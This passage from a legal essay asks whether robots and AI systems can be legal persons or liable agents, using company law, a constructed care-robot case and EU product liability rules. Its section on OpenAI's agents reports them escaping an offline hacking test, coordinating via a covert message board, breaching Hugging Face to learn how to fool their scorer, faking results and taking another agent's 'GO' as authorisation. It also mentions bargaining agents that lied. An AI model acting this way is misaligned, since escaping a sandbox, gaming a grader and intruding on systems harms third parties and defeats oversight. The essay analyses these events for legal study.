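Brożek and Jakubiec reject both extremes. They concede that a legislature could make a machine responsible, but predict that this would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action". The law depends on folk psychology, the habit of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. To show this, they imagine that a party of strict materialists wins an election and rewrites the criminal code to define offences by raised blood pressure in certain parts of the brain instead of by intention. Nobody could follow such a code, even if the science behind it were flawless.

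The example shows that criminal law needs ordinary words for states of mind, but not that only something with a mind can owe money. People readily accept that a charity or a pension fund owes them something. Brożek and Jakubiec also give tax law as an example of law that is too complicated to understand easily, but tax law is applied in practice.

They then describe Mr Y, a helpful and likeable man whose boss treats him badly. His friends sympathise with him until they learn he is an android. Brożek and Jakubiec expect that most of us would stop feeling sympathy and gratitude, and would blame him no more than we would blame a falling stone. They cite research in which children became less inclined to see robots as living and intelligent as they grew older.

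There is some evidence against this prediction about people's reactions. Maynard mentions stories of people trying to marry their AI companions, and Claggett's bill has a section forbidding such marriages. Legislators would have little need for that ban if folk psychology excluded machines as firmly as Brożek and Jakubiec suppose. But these stories don't show that the public would accept machines as defendants, since someone can be fond of a chatbot without thinking it should pay damages.

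### The company as a test

Companies pose a problem for restrictivists, because courts order companies to pay even though they have no consciousness. Waltermann describes one reply without accepting it, which is that a company is a "derived" agent because it consists of human beings and gets its agency from them. On this view, a robot working alone has no one to derive agency from.

Brożek and Jakubiec make much the same reply. They give two reasons for holding companies responsible. First, when a patient catches an infection in hospital, it may be impossible to find out who was careless, even though the infection obviously happened in the course of the hospital's work. Second, companies usually have more money than individuals. But a human act always lies behind the company's act, even if nobody can identify it. In their account, German law doesn't allow criminal proceedings against companies,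 and French and Polish law allow them only if prosecutors identify a person who committed the offence on the company's behalf.

Their hospital example also suggests how to handle harm caused by robots. If a nursing robot gives a patient the wrong medicine, it may be impossible to trace the mistake to any engineer or nurse, but it happened in the course of the hospital's work. Both of their reasons for making the hospital pay still apply, and neither requires the robot to be a person.

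The philosopher Christian List thinks companies are agents in a fuller sense, and an example in the style of his work with Philip Pettit shows why. Three managers must decide whether to dismiss a driver, and the company's rules allow it only if he was drunk and damaged the van. Anna thinks he did both. Ben thinks he was drunk but didn't damage the van. Clara thinks he damaged the van but wasn't drunk. If they vote on each question separately, a majority finds he was drunk and a majority finds he damaged the van. The company therefore dismisses him, even though two of the three managers think the rules don't allow it.

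So a company can reach a judgment that most of its managers reject, and its agency isn't simply the sum of theirs. This weakens the claim that a company is only a front for the people behind it. But a company still differs from a robot, because Anna, Ben and Clara can see the odd result and vote again.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively concludes that some AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents and legal persons, as companies do. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else, or both. A hospital's robot would therefore not need to be a Kantian moral agent if an arrangement such as insurance covered liability for the harm it caused.

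Bertolini and Episcopo deal best with the example of the company, because they separate two reasons for making something a legal person. The first is the nature of the thing itself, and they find nothing in present robots that requires the law to treat them as persons. The second is what the status would achieve. A legislature might give a certain kind of robot a narrow legal personality to keep some assets separate from its owner's, as it does for companies, without implying that the robot has a mind or any moral status.

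If lawmakers made a robot a person because of what it was, they would also have to consider rights that protected its own interests, whereas if they did it for convenience, they could give it only a bank account. Bertolini and Episcopo point out that the law treats a company as a holder of rights in some relations and as an object of other people's rights in others. For example, a company owns its warehouse, and its shareholders can sell the company. An owner could likewise sell a robot that had been made a person for convenience. But selling a robot that was rational and free in Kant's sense would be slave trading, whatever its legal status.

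In many countries an owner can already get much of this convenience without a new law. The supermarket could set up a subsidiary that owned one delivery robot and nothing else. The pensioner could sue the subsidiary, since it would be a legal person, but it might have only five hundred dollars in its account. The Ohio bill's rule about underfunded subsidiaries addresses this problem, and a legislature that created electronic persons would need a similar rule. The bill also bars AI systems from managing companies. Otherwise an owner could appoint a program to run the subsidiary, and the program would control property and lawsuits without being a legal person itself.

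### Punishing a robot

A victim who wants compensation needn't care who pays it. But punishment is supposed to fall on the offender, and it is hard to punish a robot.

If a court fines an electronic person ten thousand euros, the money comes out of the fund meant to compensate its victims, so the next victim may get less. If the owner has to refill the fund, the court has in effect fined the owner. The fine will influence the robot only if its designer has designed it to avoid losing money, and a designer who can do that could make it avoid the offence directly. A robot that learns by trial and error might change its behaviour after a penalty, but its engineers could train it to make the same change without a court case.

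Fines would be particularly unsuitable for a Kantian robot. A robot that does the right thing because it is right doesn't need the threat of a fine. It might still injure somebody because of a false belief, such as that a patient isn't allergic to penicillin, but the way to prevent that is to give it a better medical record.

Disabling a dangerous robot achieves more, since it can't hurt anyone while it is switched off. But this doesn't require convicting the robot, just as an inspector can close a faulty lift without a conviction. And if the fault is in software that runs on a thousand robots, disabling one leaves the other 999 running. Ordering the manufacturer to repair them all would protect more people.

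There are still some arguments for punishing robots. An owner who might lose an expensive machine has a reason to buy a careful one and supervise it, and Hage would count this effect on other people as a reason to hold the machine responsible. But a court can also influence the owner by fining her. A public verdict might matter to a victim who wants a court to declare that someone wronged her, but declaring that a machine did so means little unless the machine could have understood the wrong. The case for punishment is strongest when there is nobody else to pursue. If a trading program goes on defrauding people after its only owner has died, a court may want to seize the money it controls and shut it down. Even then, a court with power over the program and the money could do this without finding the program guilty.

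The public seems to want punishment anyway. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them. But they didn't believe punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let the agents have the assets or physical independence that would have made punishment possible.

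These findings count against part of Brożek and Jakubiec's prediction, since people were willing to punish a machine they didn't think had a mind. They support the rest, because the same people didn't expect the punishment to work. The wish to punish is also a poor guide for a legislature. People sometimes kick a car that won't start, and if a court satisfied the same impulse by condemning a robot, the public might become less interested in what its manufacturer had done.

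### What a robot would need besides good intentions

Legal personhood doesn't require good intentions, since greedy companies and newborn babies can both be legal persons. Good intentions don't guarantee it either. The American legislatures that classed enslaved people as property denied personhood to moral agents who were entitled to it. If a robot ever had a will of its own, its good intentions might give it a similar moral claim, but a legislature would still have to act on that claim. To make the robot answerable to its victims, the legislature would also have to give it assets and legal standing, and provide a sanction that works.

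The robot's assets would have to match the harm it might do. Suppose the law requires a fund of 50,000 euros for each robot, and one of them causes an injury that costs 400,000. If the owner's liability ends with the fund, the victim is left 350,000 euros short. Compulsory insurance could cover the difference, but it would do so equally well if the owner held the policy instead of the robot.

Standing means that a victim can bring a claim against the robot and the robot can defend itself. A register entry would give the victim a name to put on the claim. Someone would also have to act for the robot, as parents or guardians do for a baby. The owner would be a bad choice because she might have to decide whether the robot should admit a fault that was really hers.

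A sanction works if it changes what the robot, or the people in control of it, do next. Today that usually means imposing a financial cost on the owner or manufacturer, or ordering them to repair the software. A robot that could understand why its action was wrong, and change its principles accordingly, might also respond to blame. The court would then have reason to consider the robot's good intentions, at least when choosing the sanction, but the victim would still need the compensation fund.

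## Who has answered when AI systems caused harm: three disputes

AI systems have no money yet, so anyone they harm has to find a person or company to answer for the harm. An airline, the makers of a companion chatbot and OpenAI have each had to answer for something their software did, though only the airline came close to blaming the software.

### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the lower fare after his trip. He booked at the regular price, and employees later told him the airline didn't accept late applications. He claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

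Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* adds that an airline representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also given Moffatt a link to a page with the correct policy.

Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the February 2024 decision, quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), the tribunal member wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The member thought it should be obvious that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

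So the argument that made the case famous, that the chatbot was a separate entity, is the tribunal's paraphrase of a position the airline never explained. The airline's own statement was odder, because it would have applied to its check-in clerks as well as its chatbot. Even if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was a separate entity, the airline would have needed another reason not to pay, just as the courier's employer would.

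The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, it found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement through its chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on that statement. None of these findings concerns the chatbot's state of mind. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline, because the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in total.

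The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Lenczner Slaght (2024), another law firm, observes that the tribunal apparently received no evidence about what kind of chatbot Air Canada used or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore didn't have to consider how much care a company should take over a program whose answers nobody writes in advance. If Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot on thousands of fare questions, negligence would have been harder to find.

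### A chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged fourteen. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Sewell had been using Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for talking to chatbots that play characters, since April 2023. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*.

The 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Garcia's allegations, which a judge has to take as true when a defendant asks for a case to be dismissed before trial. Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family, left the basketball team, and was writing to one of the characters moments before he died. None of the messages quoted in the order shows that the chatbot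 foresaw his death, and Garcia's case didn't depend on showing that it had.

Her case depended on the app's design. She alleged that the characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, that the app displayed moving dots as if they were typing, and that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. Until August 2024, the app was rated as suitable for children of twelve.

She also alleged that the danger was foreseeable. In 2021, while the founders still worked at Google, Google refused to release their earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into what such programs wrote.

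The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app. Gervais and Nay say the defendants presented the chatbot as a neutral tool for users' creative expression. Air Canada had, on the tribunal's reading, exaggerated its chatbot's agency. Understating a chatbot's agency, as the defendants in Florida did, would have freed them from responsibility just as well.

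On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product as long as the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in ideas or expressions within it, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* explains. The lack of an age check could therefore be a defect, but a gloomy opinion expressed by a character could not. She also rejected the free-speech defence at that stage, partly because the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to Legal Newsline.

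According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), the judge let several claims go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia could pursue the product claims without proving that the chatbot, or anyone at the company, had meant to hurt her son.

She and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. So the makers did answer for the chatbot, but no jury decided whether her allegations were true. In their footnotes, Gervais and Nay sometimes describe Judge Conway's assumptions as findings. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, noting that the judge did not decide the merits or adopt any general doctrine about machines' intentions.

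### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It gave each agent a practice target and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they took control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human had directed them to do this.

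OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face for a rather petty reason. To pass the test, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in its target and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Within hours, agents found a way to produce the code without exploiting the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test, and so expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got the code.

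Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents already had the right answers, though they had not worked them out themselves, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were reached.

OpenAI identifies several causes in the agents' training and in the test. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and they adopted one another's goals with little suspicion.

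Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, but joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the message board, over 90 per cent took part. One agent wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

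A few agents refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part, and others did damage themselves to stop the transfer of private data. These agents came closest to acting as a Kantian robot would, but their refusals didn't change who had to answer for the intrusion. If 699 of the 700 attackers had refused and the last one had got in, Hugging Face would still have had a complaint against OpenAI. It would also have had one if an agent had broken something belonging to Hugging Face to protect the company's data.

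The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of their aims than GPT-4's explanation of why it wanted a user to say "monkey", because they wrote it while working rather than in answer to a question about their motives. The evidence is still limited, because the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to use unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI also chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers state that they disclosed any important removals.

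About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The faking was aimed at the scorer. To check the main conclusion, an experimenter could use Ward and colleagues' test, telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked and seeing whether they still attacked.

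OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). That may be true, but an act can be intentional without being malicious. A man who breaks into a library at night to finish a novel doesn't wish the library harm, but he still breaks in on purpose. By the definitions of Ashton and of Ward and colleagues, the agents intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, since they chose to do so as a means to their end.

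### What OpenAI knew, and what happened next

An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service they were using, and OpenAI's security team repaired it, incidentally wiping the agents' message board. The repair's leaders didn't know about the board or understand its importance, so OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

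OpenAI had also left out some protections. It has programs that read a model's reasoning and alert staff to dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it later gave the models the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold.

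Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training of new models. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning in tests of this kind. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

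In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, so the intrusion probably didn't prompt it. Both investigations were directed at companies, though neither was a finding of liability, and OpenAI didn't try to redirect them to the agents.

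### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay think such disputes become easier if we separate three questions. The first, status, is whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. The second, attribution, is whether the law should treat conduct as intentional, and whose conduct it should count as. The third, governance, is how to manage risk through practical arrangements such as insurance, regulation and liability rules.

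The Canadian tribunal, for example, addressed the chatbot's status when it denied that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it only needed to attribute the chatbot's statement to the airline. Judge Conway ruled without deciding the status of the chatbot in her case. Most of what followed the Hugging Face intrusion, such as OpenAI's new rules about alerts, concerned governance.

Gervais and Nay expect a critic to say that attribution is just personhood under another name. They reply that a legal person has a set of rights and duties, whereas attribution works for one legal purpose at a time. A court can hold an airline to its chatbot's words without enabling the chatbot to sue or open a bank account. Attribution also leaves a human or a company responsible, because the machine's conduct counts as theirs. This reply seems right, and all three disputes support it.

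They then offer five factors for deciding when to treat a machine's conduct as intentional. Lee and colleagues point out that no court has to use them. The table applies them to the three disputes, taking Garcia's allegations as true:

| Factor | Air Canada's chatbot | Character.AI | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative: how far the system goes beyond its instructions | Unknown; it gave an answer that contradicted company policy | Moderate; it composed its own replies but mostly responded to the user | High; agents chose their own methods and targets |
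| Goal persistence: whether it keeps pursuing an objective despite obstacles | None apparent | Unclear; it kept a relationship going for months | High; agents rebuilt their message board and worked for days |
| Inducement of reliance: whether its design invites trust | Yes; it was there to answer customers | Very strong | None; Hugging Face never relied on the agents |
| Opacity: whether anyone can explain its behaviour | Unknown; the tribunal apparently had no evidence | Not decided | Partial; over a thousand transcripts survive |
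| Deployment context: how risky the setting is | Ordinary sales | Children | Hacking tests with reduced safeguards |

By these factors, OpenAI's agents are the strongest candidates for intentional conduct and Air Canada's chatbot is the weakest. Yet Air Canada is the only one of the companies that a tribunal ordered to pay. The factors don't explain that result, because Moffatt didn't have to show that anyone misled him on purpose.

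Only the first two factors are really evidence of intention. Reliance, opacity and context help a court decide how much to demand of the people behind the machine, and it would be clearer to say so than to count them as evidence that the machine intended something. If a fire destroys a lift's maintenance records, a judge might reasonably hold the missing records against the owner, but their loss doesn't show that the lift had a purpose. A chatbot's aims also stay the same when the user is fourteen, although its maker's duties change.

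Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct may count as intentional for one purpose and not for another. This matters in the Hugging Face intrusion. American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and the agents seem to have done that. But Gervais and Nay would not attribute a machine's purpose to a person in order to convict her. Under their approach, a prosecutor would have to ask what people at OpenAI knew about the risk and whether they consciously disregarded it.

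### People who neither intended nor foresaw the harm

A program's actions can be attributed to people who did nothing obviously wrong. Suppose a florist rents a program to buy her flowers. She tells it to get a good price, and it invents a cheaper offer from a rival supplier, as the agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment invented budget limits. The wholesaler believes it, lowers his price and loses 3,000 euros. It seems harsh to treat the lie as the florist's, since she never intended it and had no idea that the program might lie.

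Gervais and Nay would answer that the law already does this with human agents. Someone who gives an agent discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, and human agents also surprise the people they work for. The florist chose to use the program and could have limited what it could say, whereas the wholesaler could do neither. This argument is persuasive when the choice is between the florist and the wholesaler.

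That argument is less persuasive in a dispute between the florist and the company that sold her the program, since the company knew far more about the program than she did. Gervais and Nay say courts should divide responsibility among those who develop a system, deploy it, build it into other products, or use it, according to what each controls. They don't say how large the shares should be. Where nobody can prove fault, they suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds, or making the business pay regardless of fault.

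Their comparison with employers also involves an unstated choice about how to interpret employers' liability. They write that the rule making an employer pay for an employee's carelessness treats the employee's conduct as evidence about the employer's own choices. But the courier's employer has to pay even if he did nothing wrong himself, so the accident needn't be evidence of anything he did.

If a program's conduct is only evidence against the florist, she can rebut it by showing that she chose and supervised the program carefully, and the wholesaler bears the loss. If she is liable in the way the courier's employer is, she pays however careful she was. Gervais and Nay seem to want the stricter rule for bargains that a program makes and something closer to the milder rule for design defects. Whether attribution reaches people who couldn't have foreseen the harm depends on which rule a court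 adopts.

Even the stricter rule has limits. An employer usually isn't liable if an employee leaves his work for a purpose of his own, as when a courier abandons his round to settle a private quarrel. A machine's aims could therefore matter in court. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, which suggests that they were still doing its work, though in a way it had tried to prevent. But some of them had stopped pursuing their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords for the group. If the agents had been employees, OpenAI could have argued that these particular agents were no longer working for it.

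That argument wouldn't protect OpenAI from a claim about its own carelessness. OpenAI is also a poor example of a company that couldn't have foreseen the harm, because a team inside it had seen forbidden internet access in late May. The people who restarted the tests in July may not have known this, but American courts sometimes add together what different employees knew and treat the company as knowing all of it. Similarly, under the law on dangerous animals, which Gervais and Nay also discuss, an owner who knows that his dog bites generally has to pay for the next bite, even if he kept the dog on a lead.

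For criminal punishment, Gervais and Nay answer the objection by arguing that recklessness requires a person to be actually aware of a serious risk and ignore it. The florist wasn't aware of one, so she would be safe. They add that as evidence about AI agents accumulates, people who deploy them will find it harder to claim ignorance. This is fair for a large AI company, but publishing an experiment doesn't make every shopkeeper aware of its results. At most, it shows that a shopkeeper should have known about the risk, which would make her negligent rather than reckless.

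California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy allows for these distinctions. As Lee and colleagues explain, it doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The florist might succeed in arguing that she couldn't have foreseen the harm. The company that sold her the program would find this harder to argue, because it had good reason to test whether the program lied when it bargained.

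## A well-meaning care robot injures a patient: a constructed case

In this fictional case, Edith is 84, has dementia and lives alone. A care company has put a Kantian robot in her flat to look after her at night. One icy evening she puts on her coat to visit her sister, who died ten years ago. The robot could probably keep her indoors by promising to take her in the morning. But it would not keep that promise, and false promises fail the universal law test. The robot instead acts on the maxim of telling patients the truth about a danger in order to keep them safe, which passes the test. It tells Edith that the pavement is icy and asks her to stay. It doesn't block the door, because the care company has no authority to lock her in. She goes out, slips and breaks her hip.

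The robot could also have called a nurse. Its maker had programmed it to call only when a patient was already ill or hurt. The care company could have changed this setting but never did. The robot's records contain no goal that Edith's fall would have helped it achieve.

Some carers would have told her the lie and thought it kind. Edith's lawyer doesn't need to say whether they would have been right, since a robot can refuse to lie and still phone for help.

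### The call the robot didn't make

The lawyer could claim negligence, which means that somebody failed to take reasonable care and injured Edith as a result. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Someone is careless if she omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

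B < P × L

Suppose a nurse's night visit costs 300 euros, a patient like Edith has a 2 per cent chance of a bad fall if she goes out alone on ice, and such a fall causes a loss of 50,000 euros.

P × L = 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000

Since 300 is less than 1,000, not calling was careless. The calculation doesn't include the robot's motive. Good motives don't help human defendants either. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case, a man ignored warnings about his haystack, which caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person.

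The figures hold only if calling a nurse would have prevented any fall. If the nurse would sometimes arrive too late, calling has less benefit. Edith also has to prove causation, which usually means showing that a call would more likely than not have prevented her own fall.

| Share of falls a nurse would prevent | Expected loss avoided (euros) | Careless not to call? | Would a call probably have saved Edith? |
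|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | No | No |
| 40% | 400 | Yes | No |
| 80% | 800 | Yes | Yes |

If the nurse had only a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time, Edith can prove that the company was careless and still lose, because the nurse would probably have come too late anyway. A company whose nurses live far away could therefore be careless every night and rarely have to pay damages.

The formula also implies, awkwardly for a Kantian robot, that the robot was careless not to make a false promise, because making one would have been no burden. The maker could reply that lying creates risks too, since patients who catch the robot lying may ignore its next warning. A court could also decide that reasonable care never requires deceit. The court wouldn't have to choose between these answers with a nurse available, but it might if nobody had been on call that night.

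A Kantian may dislike the whole calculation, because it lets the company weigh an injury to Edith's hip against its own money. If a nurse cost 1,100 euros, the calculation would allow the company to leave Edith at risk. But a company that spent without limit on every small risk couldn't afford to provide the care that Edith and others need.

### Whose carelessness was it?

The robot isn't a legal person, so Edith can't sue it. The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs resemble agents who act for someone else, but lack intentions. They conclude that courts should hold the programs, and in practice the people and companies behind them, to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do.

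This could apply to the care company in two ways. The company may have been careless itself, by leaving a confused patient alone at night with a robot that called nobody until she was hurt. It may also be vicariously liable, as the courier's employer was for the courier's driving. Strictly, vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and the robot is not an employee and can't commit one. Ayres and Balkin would extend the idea by analogy, because they think nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. The company would have had to pay if a human carer had watched Edith leave and phoned nobody, so by their reasoning it should also pay when a robot does the same.

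This is a good rule for preventing evasion, but it doesn't fully specify how careful the robot has to be. A human carer might have dozed off at three in the morning without being careless, but a robot doesn't doze and can place a call in a second. If a court compared it only with a human carer, the company could avoid liability for a robot that was much less careful than it could easily have been. It seems better to ask what precautions would have been easy for this robot.

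Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption is too broad for Edith's case. Her fall was foreseeable, so the robot would count as having intended it, even though the chance was only 2 per cent and the robot had tried to talk her out of going. The American legal rule that Ayres and Balkin cite in support is narrower, because it applies to consequences that a person knows are certain or substantially certain. Edith doesn't need the presumption, since negligence doesn't require intent.

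She also doesn't need to prove Ayres and Balkin's premise that today's programs lack intentions in the human sense, which Ward and colleagues' tests give some reason to doubt. A court can apply an objective standard just as easily whether or not the robot has intentions, as a court did to the man with the haystack.

### A robot can pass Kant's test and still be defective

Edith could also sue the robot's maker for a defective design. Many American courts use a risk-utility test to decide whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Her lawyer could easily propose an alternative in which the same robot still refuses to lie but calls a nurse when a confused patient opens the front door at night.

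Kant's test only rejects maxims, so a robot that has rejected the false promise still has to look for something else to do. This one chose a warning that a woman with dementia was unlikely to follow. The maker might object that the robot did exactly what the test required, and the test was a reliable way to rule out a bad action. The defect was the poor method the maker had given the robot for finding good actions.

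In the European Union, Edith wouldn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by their defective products. She would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The directive counts software as a product, so she could also claim against another company that had supplied the robot's decision-making program as a component, if a defect in that program made the robot defective.

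A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list would help Edith:

- The needs of the intended users. The company gave the robot to confused patients, who can't be relied on to heed a warning.
- Foreseeable use. People with dementia often try to leave home.
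- The product's purpose. If the maker sold the robot to keep patients from harm, its failure to do so counts against it.

The maker would owe Edith the same amount even if the care company should have changed the setting, because another party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. Under the directive, the care company would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the robot, and leaving a setting unchanged is not a modification. But the directive preserves other claims under national law, so Edith could still sue the company for negligence.

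Proving a defect in a complicated program is difficult, so the directive helps Edith in two main ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and Edith shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

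### Which robots the European rules cover

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December". The 1985 directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May 2026.

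The date Edith's robot reached the market determines which directive applies, not the date of her fall. If the maker sold it in November 2026 and she falls in 2029, the old directive applies. It also imposes strict liability, and the robot is a physical product under either directive, but Edith would not get the new directive's help with evidence.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that by early November only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany should also count as finished, because A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that it published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*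 (2026) noted that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

These delays could matter to Edith because a directive generally binds governments, not companies. In a country that missed the deadline, she couldn't sue the maker on the directive alone. The details also vary between countries. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes it easier to obtain a presumption, and German courts can order disclosure from outsiders such as a software supplier.

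The UK isn't bound by the directive, but its Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that proposes treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

A second European law would have helped Edith against the care company, but it was never adopted. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims outside contract law, such as negligence. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that it would have created a rebuttable "presumption of causality" and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The official notice, the Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*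 (2025), appeared on 6 October 2025.

So Edith gets new help against the maker but has to rely on national rules of evidence against the company that put the robot in her flat. This is strange if the company's choices did more to cause the accident than the maker's.

### Negligence or strict liability?

If the maker or the care company wants to keep its costs down, strict liability and negligence give it much the same reason to have the robot call a nurse. Suppose each outing without a nurse causes an expected loss of 1,000 euros, and a nurse costs 300 euros and prevents 80 per cent of falls. Calling the nurse then lowers the expected total to 500 euros, of which 300 is for the nurse and 200 for the remaining falls. A company that expects to pay for its carelessness will choose the call under either rule.

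The rules differ over who bears the remaining 200 euros. Under negligence, patients do, because the company took reasonable care. If the company were strictly liable for every fall, it would bear that cost and have to count it when deciding how many patients to leave with robots. The European directive doesn't go that far, because it covers only harm caused by a defect, and a patient can fall even when the robot is well designed.

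Many American scholars favour some form of strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article concerns foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and which can do many different jobs. Ramakrishnan cites Matthew Scherer, who proposed strict liability for AI that no specialised agency had certified as safe, and Renee Henson, who defends it for catastrophic harms.

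Ramakrishnan argues that a developer may release too little if it has to pay for all the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit. A model that finds security flaws in software, for example, may protect millions of people who never pay its developer. In a negligence case, judges can take this wider benefit into account when they decide what care was reasonable. Ramakrishnan also points out that negligence covers harm from models that developers use internally or fail to protect from thieves, where there may be no sale and so no product liability.

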